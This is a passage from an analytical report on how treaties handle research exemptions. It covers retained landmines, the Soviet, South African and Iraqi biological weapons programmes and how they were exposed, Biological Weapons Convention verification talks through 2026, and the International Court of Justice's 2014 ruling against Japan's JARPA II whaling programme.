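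Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Finland's departure had the largest effect on retained stocks because it still held one of the largest. Its mines no longer count towards the treaty's total, so the total has fallen by thousands without anyone having to destroy a mine. Finland is now free to use them as weapons, although they would add little to its defences compared with the million it once had. The withdrawal shows, on a small scale, how a stock kept for research or training can lawfully return to military use.

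### Who decides, and who checks afterwards

The table compares the three arrangements.

| Question | Antarctic research fishing | Ocean fertilisation | Landmines kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | CCAMLR, by consensus, for larger catches | The lead government, after consulting others | The government that keeps the mines |
| Does anyone test the need beforehand? | Yes, the Scientific Committee reviews larger plans | Yes, for every experiment that a government assesses | No |
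| Does anyone check actual use against the plan? | Partly: CCAMLR compares catch data, but the ship's own government investigates | Partly: the lead government sets monitoring conditions and reports the effects | Hardly: yearly totals, with details of use voluntary |

Only CCAMLR takes the decision away from the government that wants to do the research. The ocean framework requires a closer examination of whether an experiment is needed, but a determined government can still approve a weak plan. The landmine rule has the strictest wording of the three but receives the least scrutiny. The large unused stocks suggest that strict wording does little good when each government interprets it alone.

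Checking how much a state or laboratory actually used requires evidence to compare with its report. CCAMLR's scientists had catch rates from other ships, and OPCW inspectors can compare a laboratory's stock of chemicals with its records. A landmine report gives only the government's own count. Requiring every state to report how many mines it used, and in which training courses, would let treaty members compare similar programmes with little extra work. This would not reveal false reports, but it would make it harder for states to justify keeping mines they don't use.

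The arrangements also differ in what happens when governments disagree. If CCAMLR's members cannot agree on a large research catch, the ship has to stay out, so the government that wants to fish has to persuade the others. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a government with 12,000 mines can keep them all while members disagree about whether that is too many.

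## Detecting weapons work hidden behind permitted research

Governments admit to having research ships and stores of training mines, even when others doubt the numbers, but the Soviet Union denied having any biological weapons work at all. It was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, the states that keep the treaty's official documents. Throughout the treaty's first 17 years, it ran the largest biological weapons programme ever known and hid it behind vaccine research, drug making and crop protection. An accident, defectors and a change of government exposed the programme after the convention's own procedures had failed to do so.

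### Biopreparat and its cover

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces a second, much larger programme to a decision the leadership made between 1969 and 1971, at about the time the United States gave up its own biological weapons. One of its main promoters was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and wanted Soviet biology to catch up with Western genetic engineering. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but several weapons scientists said in interviews that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research and used it to win influence and funding. If so, the weapons programme was also a way to fund the ordinary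 biology that hid it.

In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that also made real medicines. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Soviet bioweapons programme had five military microbiology sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories that worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), who had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief, later told the US Congress that more than 60,000 people had worked on the programme in the late 1980s. That is one defector's estimate, and it probably includes many people who did routine work and knew little about the programme's purpose.

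Secrecy inside the programme limited what any one person could reveal. Zilinskas found that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. They learned some of what they knew from military colleagues who talked too freely. The official documents are still classified.

The research exemption suited this arrangement because an institute that develops plague vaccine may lawfully grow plague bacteria. Some Russians still describe the programme as defensive. The current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute has praised him for persuading the leadership that the country needed "biosecurity programs".

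### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, began to die of anthrax. After reports reached the Western press in early 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors later reported that 96 people had fallen ill, 79 from eating infected meat and 17 through the skin, and that 64 had died.

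The explanation was believable because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and animals south of the city had died of it that spring. Two Soviet physicians presented the explanation at meetings in the United States in 1988. Four of the scientists who later disproved it attended and found it plausible but in need of more evidence.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes the team's visits to the city in 1992 and 1993, which became possible after the Soviet Union broke up. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from other sources. The most useful was a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate their families. The researchers compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives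 and friends of 43 of the dead, along with nine survivors or their families, to find out where each patient had been before falling ill. These sources gave them 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

The team knew where 66 of the 77 lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably spent their days in the first week of April. The map placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, which ran from a military microbiology site called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

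Weather records date the exposure to Monday 2 April, when the wind blew along the strip for most of the day, as it seldom did during the rest of the month. Five of the patients lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it that began that Monday. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later. Bad meat could not easily have produced this pattern, and the autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

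The study proved that anthrax had escaped from a military site and that the official explanation was false, but not that the site was making weapons. Officials there said they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine, which the convention allows. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, an amount a vaccine laboratory might well have. They wrote that nobody outside yet knew what work had been done at the compound or what had caused the release.

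On the second question, Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He was working elsewhere in 1979, so his account is second-hand. Western inspectors have never been able to check it at the site.

### From the first defector to Yeltsin's admission

By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had plenty of intelligence about the Soviet programme, but it did not persuade their leaders to act. That changed when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989 and described the work from the inside. President George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed in 1990 to let American and British experts visit.

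David Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, gives a British inspector's account of what followed. The two sides spent months negotiating the length of the visits, the limits of each site and even the vaccinations the visitors needed. The delay gave Soviet officials time to clean up and rehearse cover stories. In January 1991 the visitors finally toured four Biopreparat institutes, chosen because Pasechnik knew them well. Several things did not fit the medical and agricultural explanations:

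- At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers, which are sealed rooms for studying germs in the air. They also resisted a close look at a chamber built for explosions. Vaccine researchers may need to expose animals to airborne germs, but they have no obvious reason to spread the germs with explosives.
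- At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff said they were doing research on smallpox, and senior officials contradicted them. International rules allowed only two laboratories in the world to keep the smallpox virus, and Koltsovo was not one of them.
- At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

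A Soviet team visited four American sites in December 1991. It found decaying bunkers and equipment from the weapons programme that the United States had ended in 1969, and claimed that they were a capability kept in reserve. But Alibek, who was on the team, later said the visit had convinced him that the American programme was over. He left for the United States in 1992.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work that year and publicly acknowledged that it had violated the convention. He had been the regional Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak.

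### Why the three-power inspections collapsed

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, and working groups would arrange similar access to sites in the other two countries and exchange information about past programmes. Yeltsin had also ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. When it met that November, the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators mostly watched. The investigators then concluded that the institute was doing nothing wrong.

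The inspectors visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, including Obolensk for a second time. At the other three they saw signs of weapons work done after the convention took effect in 1975: large-scale production lines in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, stronger containment than the current work needed, and space for filling weapons. They could not follow up everything they saw. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other organisations that also worried the inspectors, but Russia treated these as legally separate sites and would open their buildings only if the inspectors gave up another of their four visits.

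In return, Russian teams visited three American sites and a British vaccine company in early 1994. The drug company Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it let them in. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's business. But the affair alarmed the American drug industry, which became an important critic of inspections under the convention. The British company, Evans Medical, had help from government advisers and showed the Russians around without much trouble.

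The inspections broke down over military sites. The agreement left access to these sites for later negotiation, and Russia never let the British and Americans into them. Talks continued through 1994 but led to no further visits. After Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials went back to saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the old capability Russia dismantled.

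The visitors knew from a defector where to look, but they never obtained a full confession. They reported only to their own governments, and Kelly wrote that the reports were still classified in 2002. The convention's other members therefore had to rely on Yeltsin's statement, defectors' books and whatever the American and British governments chose to tell them.

### Project Coast and Al Hakam

South Africa had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention for several years when its military began Project Coast in the early 1980s under Wouter Basson, an army doctor. The project's official purpose was to protect troops against chemical and biological weapons they might face in Angola. The biological work took place at Roodeplaat Research Laboratories near Pretoria, a front company that also did genuine safety tests for paying customers.

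The programme was much smaller than the Soviet one, and its size attracted no attention. It first ran into serious trouble in the early 1990s, during inquiries into covert military operations and missing money. In 1997 police arrested Basson on drug charges and found trunks full of project documents. The next year scientists told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated crimes of the apartheid era, that they had supplied poisons for killing opponents of the government. A judge acquitted Basson of all criminal charges in 2002, so the best evidence about the programme is this testimony and the documents.

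Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not become a full member until 1991, when the terms that ended the Gulf War required it. Its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, stood in the desert south-west of Baghdad. Iraqi officials told UN inspectors that it made animal feed and, later, a biological pesticide. The inspectors had doubts because the buildings were widely spaced and heavily guarded, some of the storage was in bunkers, and the feed made little commercial sense.

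The best evidence came from suppliers abroad. In 1995 the inspectors established that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, most of it in 1988. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but hospitals use far less and buy it in small packs. Much of Iraq's had arrived in large drums. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents at Al Hakam but denied putting them into weapons. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents and handed over many documents. UN inspectors had Al Hakam destroyed in 1996.

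The table compares the signs that gave each programme away.

| Sign | Soviet Union | South Africa | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Useful: production lines too large for the stated work | No help: the laboratory was small | Useful: a large, spread-out plant for a cheap product |
| Secrecy | Weak: closed institutes were normal in the Soviet Union | Weak: the front companies looked like ordinary businesses | Useful: bunkers and guards around a feed factory |
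| Missing products | Useful: costly equipment with thin civilian explanations | Weak: real customers paid for some of the work | Useful: too little feed to justify the plant |
| Procurement | Little public evidence | Useful: the money trail led to investigations | Decisive: the growth medium had no credible civilian use |
| Insiders | Decisive: Pasechnik, then Alibek | Decisive, but only after the programme had ended | Important: Kamel's flight led to a fuller confession |

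Insiders mattered in all three cases, and Iraq was the only one where inspectors forced the first admission without an insider's help. The inspectors in Iraq had powers that no inspector has had under the convention. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to give them access to any site and to destroy whatever they found, and it kept trade sanctions in place until Iraq complied. The inspectors could also ask foreign companies what they had sold to Iraq, and Iraq could not destroy those companies' records.

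Insiders can also be wrong or dishonest. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States relied heavily on an Iraqi informant who described mobile biological weapons laboratories. Searches after the invasion found none, and he later admitted inventing the story. Pasechnik's account was more reliable partly because inspectors could compare it with what they saw at the institutes he named.

Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif's introduction to the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* cites a study of 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. A reliable way to clear innocent countries would therefore be nearly as useful as a reliable way to detect weapons programmes.

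### Yearly reports

The convention's members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports, officially called confidence-building measures, and expanded them in 1991. The reports cover high-containment laboratories, defence programmes, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks, and offensive or defensive work since 1946. Members have made a political commitment to file them, but it is not legally binding. Fewer than half of the members took part for most of the system's history, though somewhat more than half have done so in recent years.

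The Soviet Union filed reports from the first round in 1987, while Biopreparat was at its height. A decade later, the United States left its three secret projects out of its reports. Nobody checks the reports, so a government willing to lie about a weapons laboratory can lie in them too.

The reports can still be useful when other evidence turns up. If a defector describes an anthrax laboratory that is missing from his country's forms, the omission is awkward to explain. If reporting were compulsory, it would be harder to explain because the omission would itself be a breach. In a 2002 paper, the British government acknowledged that the reports' lack of legal force had had "an adverse effect on their success" (Rissanen, 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*), but it did not propose making any of them mandatory.

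### The inspection protocol of 2001

From 1995 to 2001 the members negotiated a protocol that would have given the convention its own inspectorate. States would have had to declare their defence programmes and certain other facilities. Inspectors would have visited some of these sites at random and others to clear up questions, and a state that suspected a violation could have requested a full investigation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. According to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), other governments knew Washington was critical of the draft, but few expected it to abandon the negotiations as well.

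According to SIPRI, the main American objections were that the protocol would not detect cheating and that a country could cheat, pass inspection and then claim to be complying. The United States also objected that inspections would endanger the secrets of biotechnology companies and of its own biodefence laboratories. openDemocracy traces the doubt about detecting cheating partly to the research exemption. Because the convention permits defensive work, inspectors who found a secret military laboratory studying dangerous microbes could not conclude anything from that alone.

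Rissanen, who followed the negotiations in Geneva, thought American complaints that other countries were cheating strengthened the case for inspections. With inspections, members would have a recognised way to investigate a charge and act together if it proved true, instead of only accusing one another.

The inspections of the 1990s partly support both sides. The Russian inquiry that cleared Pasechnik's institute gave the kind of false reassurance that the Americans feared. At other sites, however, specialists found plenty of evidence that contradicted the official story, even though their visits were restricted. The objection about trade secrets looks weaker, since Evans Medical coped well and Kelly saw little risk to Pfizer. Random visits would probably not have found a hidden laboratory, but they would have made it riskier to hide weapons work inside a declared institute, as Biopreparat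 did.

At the review conference in late 2001, the United States instead proposed international investigations of suspicious outbreaks and voluntary talks to clear up suspicions. The European Union wanted investigators to be able to visit suspicious facilities too. Under the American plan, the country under investigation would have controlled the area around the outbreak, so in Sverdlovsk the Soviet authorities would have been in control.

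Less than two hours before the conference was due to end, the American delegation proposed yearly meetings in exchange for formally ending the protocol negotiations. Delegates from every region were dismayed, and the conference adjourned until the following November. When it resumed, members settled for yearly meetings with no power to negotiate a binding agreement.

### Russia's complaint in 2022

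Under the convention, a member that suspects a violation can call a meeting to consult (Article V) or ask the UN Security Council to investigate (Article VI). Cuba used Article V in 1997 over the crop pest it accused the United States of spreading. Nobody had used Article VI before 2022.

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The US Defense Department had openly funded many of these laboratories since 2005, to improve disease surveillance and make their collections of microbes more secure. As evidence, Russia cited the military funding, the dangerous microbes and the export of samples. Ukraine and the United States replied that this was ordinary public health work. At Russia's request, members of the Biological Weapons Convention met in Geneva in September to discuss the accusation. Most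 of the governments that spoke considered it unfounded, but the meeting made no finding because that required consensus.

Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate. On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten abstained. The proposal failed because it needed nine votes. Even with nine, any one of the three opponents could have vetoed it, and Russia could likewise veto any complaint against itself.

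Russia had poor evidence for its accusation, but it cited signs that had been meaningful in the Soviet case: military funding, dangerous microbes and officials' reluctance to talk. Honest programmes often show these signs too. With no neutral inspectorate to visit the laboratories and report what it found, states mostly judged the accusation by what they already thought of Russia and the United States.

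### The compliance talks in late 2026

The members returned to verification in December 2022, when a review conference created a working group to strengthen the convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, later told delegates that the conference's main achievement had been "to break a 21-year-old deadlock", according to a United Nations transcript. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the group missed its target of finishing in December 2025. The group, which works by consensus, added a session in February 2026.

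By the end of the August session, delegates had at least provisionally agreed to 93.5% of the draft report, including the section on yearly reports and most of the section on compliance, according to CBW Events. They can still withdraw their agreement to any part if the report as a whole fails. Russia and Iran have raised the most objections in recent sessions. Russia also wants members to consider its proposal for a new form for reporting military laboratories abroad, a subject it raised in its 2022 complaint.

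The draft would set up another working group to discuss inspections, but would not create any. According to another United Nations transcript, the Dutch diplomat who led the talks on this section proposed three subjects for the group: banned activities, agents and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. These closely follow Article I, so the experts would have to discuss what evidence could show that a state has more of a microbe than its peaceful work requires. In August, delegates still disagreed about whether any eventual system could be legally binding, a question the United States had raised.

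The American position has changed since 2001, at least in principle. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify the convention, and his officials presented the idea in Geneva that December. CBW Events found that many aspects of the proposal were still unresolved.

The working group began its last scheduled session on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. UN secretary-general António Guterres warned in a video message that day that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). If the group agrees on a report, it will go to the review conference in 2027. The chairman wants that conference to be able to implement the decisions immediately, because the next is not due until 2032.

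## Judging whether a disputed programme is research

Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine ended without a finding because the governments judging it could not agree. The dispute over Japanese whaling, by contrast, could go to judges because Australia and Japan had both accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In May 2010 Australia asked the court to rule on JARPA II, the larger programme that followed JARPA in the Antarctic. Japan objected that Australia's acceptance excluded disputes over sea boundaries, and that part of the hunt took place in waters Australia claimed. The judges unanimously rejected the objection because Japan claimed no waters there, so the two countries had no boundary to dispute.

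### What Japan planned and what it caught

Japan submitted its research plan in March 2005 and began the hunt that November. The plan had four aims:

1. to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, including the whales' numbers, breeding, food and exposure to pollutants
2. to model competition between whale species
3. to track how the boundaries between whale stocks shift
4. to improve the method of setting catch limits for minke whales

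The second aim drew on the idea that minke whales may have multiplied because whalers had killed so many fin and humpback whales, which eat the same krill (small crustaceans). As the larger whales recovered, minke numbers might fall again. Japan said it did not intend to prove this idea, only to build a model that could explore it and others, such as the effects of climate change.

The yearly target was 850 minke whales, plus or minus 10%, so the permit allowed up to 935. JARPA's maximum had been 440. Japan also planned to kill 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year, after a two-year trial with ten fin whales a year and no humpbacks. The ships followed lines that scientists had set beforehand. When a crew found whales of a target species within three nautical miles of the line, it took the whale if it was alone, or two at random if there was a group.

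The table shows the catches. The figure for three seasons together is what remains of the court's total of about 3,600 minke whales.

| Season | Minke (target 850) | Fin (target 10, then 50) | Humpback (target 0, then 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 853 | 10 | 0 |
| 2006/07 | 505 | 0–3 | 0 |
| 2007/08 | 551 | 0–3 | 0 |
| 2010/11 | 170 | 0–3 | 0 |
| 2012/13 | 103 | 0–3 | 0 |
| 2008/09, 2009/10 and 2011/12 | About 1,400 in all | 0–3 each | 0 |

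The crews met the minke target only in the first season, and over eight seasons they killed little more than half of the 6,800 minkes planned. Japan also planned to kill 270 fin whales and 250 humpbacks in the first seven seasons, but it killed only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks.

### The two-part test

The judges first had to choose a standard of review, meaning how closely to examine a decision Japan had already made. Japan initially argued that they could ask only whether the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted a stricter standard, that the decision must be supported by "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence". According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014), Judge Hisashi Owada traced this wording to a World Trade Organization ruling in a dispute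 over hormones in beef.

The court set out its own two-part test in paragraph 67 of the judgment, and a programme had to pass both parts. The court would ask first whether the programme involved scientific research. It would then ask whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research, by examining whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. In paragraph 68 the court added that it would look to the government that issued the permits to explain the objective basis for its decision. This mattered because much of the case against JARPA II was that Japan could not supply such explanations.

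JARPA II passed the first part easily. Its scientists collected and analysed data systematically, and its aims fell within the categories in the IWC's guidelines, so the court accepted, in paragraph 127, that the programme could "broadly be characterized" as scientific research.

It did so without defining scientific research. Australia had offered a definition with four requirements, based largely on the evidence of Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist it had called as an expert:

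- clear and achievable aims that matter for managing whales
- suitable methods, with killing only where nothing else would work
- peer review
- no harm to the stock

The court answered that these requirements described what one expert considered good research, rather than what the treaty's words meant. Peer review is normal in science, for example, but the convention provides for review by the Scientific Committee. The court also refused to treat the IWC's resolutions against lethal research as binding interpretations of Article VIII. Many had passed without Japan's support, and those that Japan had accepted only asked governments to consider other methods. The court rejected Australia's definition but saw no need to write its own, because it could decide the case on the second part of the test.

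Australia had quoted Japanese officials who wanted to keep the whaling industry going. In paragraph 97 the court replied that governments often pursue several goals with one policy, and that officials' private motives neither disqualify a programme nor justify it. The research aims alone must be enough to justify the killing. If a study needs 100 whales, a government may kill 100 even if it also wants to keep whalers employed, but it may not kill 300 for that purpose. The court also held that Japan could sell meat from the whales its research required, but could not kill more whales to raise money.

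With this approach, the judges did not have to call Japan dishonest, and they avoided the problem of proving intent that has troubled the biological weapons treaty. They could compare Japan's stated aims with its documented plan, calculations and catches.

### The evidence on design

The table lists the matters the court examined under the second part of the test, with the paragraphs of the judgment that deal with each.

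| Factor | Paragraphs | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal methods | 128–144 | No evidence that Japan had studied whether they could replace some of the killing |
| Overlap with JARPA | 147–153 | Similar aims and methods, but about twice the minke target |
| Start before JARPA's final review | 154–156 | Suggests that the timing was not strictly scientific |
| Choice of sample sizes | 157–198 | Little analysis or justification |
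| Targets compared with catches | 199–212 | A large gap, and no change to the plan |
| Time frame | 214–216 | No end date |
| Scientific output | 217–219 | Limited |
| Cooperation with other scientists | 220–222 | Less than the subject called for |

Both sides agreed that nobody can examine a whale's internal organs or stomach contents without killing it, so the court accepted that some killing was reasonable. But it expected Japan to have considered whether skin samples, satellite tags and sighting surveys could provide some of the data instead. The IWC's guidelines called for this, and Japan said that it killed no more whales than it considered necessary. Australia's experts also said that these techniques had improved greatly over the previous 20 years.

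During the hearings a judge asked Japan what analysis it had done before setting its targets, and Japan pointed to two documents. One was a single page from 1997 that summarised a disagreement within the Scientific Committee. The other was an unpublished paper from 2007, two years after the programme began, which discussed JARPA rather than JARPA II. The paper favoured lethal methods partly because they "could recover the cost for research". It did not show that Japan had weighed the alternatives, and it gave the court reason to think that money had influenced the design.

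Japan also had trouble explaining how the two programmes were related. To justify doubling the minke catch, it told the court that JARPA II's aims were "different and more sophisticated". But it also relied on JARPA's reasons for killing whales at all, so it described the research items and methods as "basically the same". Both statements could be true, since scientists can use old methods for new aims, but Japan then had to show why the new aims needed so many more whales.

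The court also questioned the timing. Japan said that waiting for the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA would have left a gap of one or two years in the data. Its crews killed 853 minke whales in the first season, and the court asked why Japan had not instead continued to take up to 440 during the two trial years. That would have kept the data continuous, and the reviewers' advice could have shaped the larger programme.

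### Working out how many whales

The choice of sample sizes takes up about two fifths of the court's analysis under the second part of the test, and one of Japan's own calculations shows why. The researchers planned to examine a sample of whales each year to see whether the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant was changing. The number of whales they needed depended on the share at the start, how small a change they wanted to detect, and how many years they allowed.

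The table gives some of Japan's results, assuming that 90% of mature females were pregnant at the start.

| Yearly fall to be detected | Whales per year, over 6 years | Whales per year, over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

Small changes in the assumptions have large effects on the required sample, because a trend is easier to tell from chance variation when it is steeper or the study is longer. As a rule of thumb, doubling the change to be detected cuts the yearly sample to about a quarter, and doubling the length of the study cuts it to about an eighth. Japan's figures follow this pattern closely. Going from a 1% fall to a 2% fall over six years reduces the sample from 1,617 to 348. Going from six years to twelve, for a 1.5% fall, reduces it from 663 to 87.

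The longer study would also kill far fewer whales, 1,044 over twelve years (87 a year) instead of 3,978 over six (663 a year). But a harmful decline would continue for twice as long before the researchers could be confident that it was real, so a scientist could reasonably prefer either design.

The Japanese researchers chose the six-year period and a fall of between 1% and 1.5%, which gave a range of 663 to 1,617 whales for this question. They made similar choices for other questions, including the age at which whales mature and the thickness of their blubber. They then settled on 850, which would serve most of the questions. Australia complained that Japan had not explained the choices that went into the equation behind these figures, and alleged that Japan had started with 850 and worked backwards. Australia did not dispute the equation itself.

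The court declined to say whether detecting a 1.5% change was scientifically better than detecting a 2% change. It asked only whether Japan had shown a reasonable basis for its choice. Six research questions produced the total sample size, but the plan gave a real explanation for only one, the age at sexual maturity. It gave little or no explanation for the other five, although the choices consistently led to a figure of about 850 whales. The court did not find that Japan had started from that figure and made its choices to fit, but it said in paragraph 195 that the missing explanations supported Australia's allegation that it had.

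Japan's reasons for the six-year period also changed during the case. In its written argument, it said that it needed at least three readings from each research area, which took six years because the ships visited each area every other season. At the hearings, it first said that six years matched the programme's own review cycle, then withdrew this and said that the period matched the review cycle for the IWC's method of setting catch limits. Lars Walløe, the Norwegian scientist whom Japan called as its expert, called the period "arbitrary". The court objected that the plan gave no reason for choosing six years and that Japan could not settle on one afterwards, though it did not consider the period unreasonable in itself.

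The figures for the larger whales weakened Japan's case more. Japan used a twelve-year period for fin and humpback whales, which kept the samples small. Even so, its researchers calculated that they needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a particular change in age at maturity, and the plan allowed for 50. Walløe added that the fin whale work was "not very well conceived". Most of the fin whales lived north of the research area, and the ships could haul aboard only the smaller ones, so the sample could not be random.

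These flaws affected the minke target too. Japan had justified raising it from 440 to 850 mainly by citing its new aims of studying the ecosystem and modelling competition between species. Under the plan, those aims required data from dead fin and humpback whales. If the samples of those whales were too small to be useful, and would be completed six years later than the minke samples, the new aims could not explain why Japan needed nearly twice as many minke whales. This is the most persuasive part of the judgment, because the court could reach that conclusion from Japan's own numbers without preferring one side's science.

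Some of the expert evidence favoured Japan. Walløe had done his own calculations and thought the minke target was about the right size, but he did not give the court those calculations. He also believed that the need for funding had influenced the target, and saw nothing wrong with that. Mangel said that a smaller catch could achieve nearly the same accuracy, and Japan did not refute him.

### The evidence on catches and results

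Japan had several explanations for catching so few whales. It had dropped humpbacks at the request of the IWC's chair. A fire had damaged the factory ship in 2006/07, and Japan accused the protest group Sea Shepherd of ramming its vessels and throwing bottles of acid at them. Australia suspected catches were low because Japanese consumers were buying less whale meat. The court thought no single reason could account for the shortfall, but it noted that minke catches had fallen to 505 and 551 before the sabotage that Japan described.

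A shortfall alone would have been weak evidence against Japan, because a fire or a ramming can reduce the catch even when a study is well designed. The court gave more weight to how Japan responded. Year after year, Japan issued permits with the same targets and aims. It told the court that smaller catches could still produce useful results if the programme ran for longer or accepted less accuracy, which made it harder to argue that 850 had been necessary. It also said that non-lethal data on fin and humpback whales could improve its models, which raised the question of why it had to kill minke whales for the same models. But if it had instead said that the small catches had ruined the research, it would have had to explain why it was still killing whales.

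The published results were thin for a programme that had killed about 3,600 whales. Some delay was natural, because the main findings could not have appeared before the first six-year phase ended in 2011. But Japan cited only two peer-reviewed papers, which together used data from nine minke whales and did not address the programme's aims. It had also given three talks at symposia and sent eight papers to the Scientific Committee, but six of those papers were reports on voyages.

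The last two factors look weaker. Japan said that monitoring an ecosystem has no natural end, and the same is true of monitoring the weather. The court's better point was that the IWC's guidelines asked for intermediate targets, which would have let reviewers judge the programme's progress. On cooperation, Walløe said that foreign scientists would find it difficult to join for personal and political reasons. A boycott by people who oppose killing whales does not show that the work is unscientific. But Japan's only evidence of cooperation with other Japanese institutes concerned JARPA, the earlier programme.

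The court concluded in paragraph 227 that the evidence, taken as a whole, did not establish that the programme's design and implementation were reasonable for its stated aims. It did not rank the factors or say how many a programme could fail.

### The ruling and the orders

Twelve judges voted that the permits fell outside Article VIII, and four voted against. Without the exemption, the ordinary whaling rules applied, and the same majority found that Japan had broken three of them:

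- the zero limit on commercial catches, in every year since 2005 in which it had issued permits
- the ban on using factory ships for whales other than minkes, in the seasons when crews killed fin whales
- the ban on commercial whaling in the Southern Ocean Sanctuary, also in those seasons (Japan had formally objected to the sanctuary rule for minke whales, so it did not bind Japan for that species)

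The court reached these findings without deciding whether JARPA II was commercial. It reasoned that the convention's limits apply to all whaling except whaling for research or for the subsistence of aboriginal peoples, whatever the whalers' motives.

Japan won one point, by thirteen votes to three. The majority found that it had complied with paragraph 30 of the Schedule because it had sent the Scientific Committee its plan, with the required information, before issuing the first permit. The three dissenting judges thought the duty to cooperate meant more than submitting the right documents. Sixty-three of the committee's scientists had refused to review the plan in 2005 because the review of JARPA was unfinished.

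The court ordered Japan to revoke any existing permits for JARPA II and to issue no more under that programme. Australia had also asked for an order against any future permits that were not for scientific research. The court considered this unnecessary because every member already had that obligation, but said it expected Japan to take account of the judgment's reasoning when considering new permits.

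### Can research fail to be for research?

In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, one of the four dissenting judges found it paradoxical that, under the test, a programme could be scientific research without being for purposes of scientific research. He wrote that if Japan had not designed JARPA II for research, it must have ended up doing research by accident.

Article VIII exempts the killing of whales, so the research has to justify the killing itself. Suppose a clinic needs 10 millilitres of blood from each volunteer for a genuine study, but draws 400 and sells the rest. The study is research, but nobody would say that the clinic drew all 400 millilitres for it. Similarly, scientists may do real work on whales that a government had no scientific reason to kill in such numbers. The court said in paragraph 71 that killing whales in a programme that involves research is not automatically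 killing them for research.

This answers the charge of contradiction but leaves a difficulty. In the clinic, the first 10 millilitres are still for the study. By the same reasoning, if JARPA II could have justified 400 minke whales, one might expect the court to condemn only the catch above that number. Instead, it rejected the permits entirely and never said whether a smaller number would have been lawful. The best defence of that ruling is that each permit covered a single study design, and judges who will not choose between scientific methods cannot redesign a study either.

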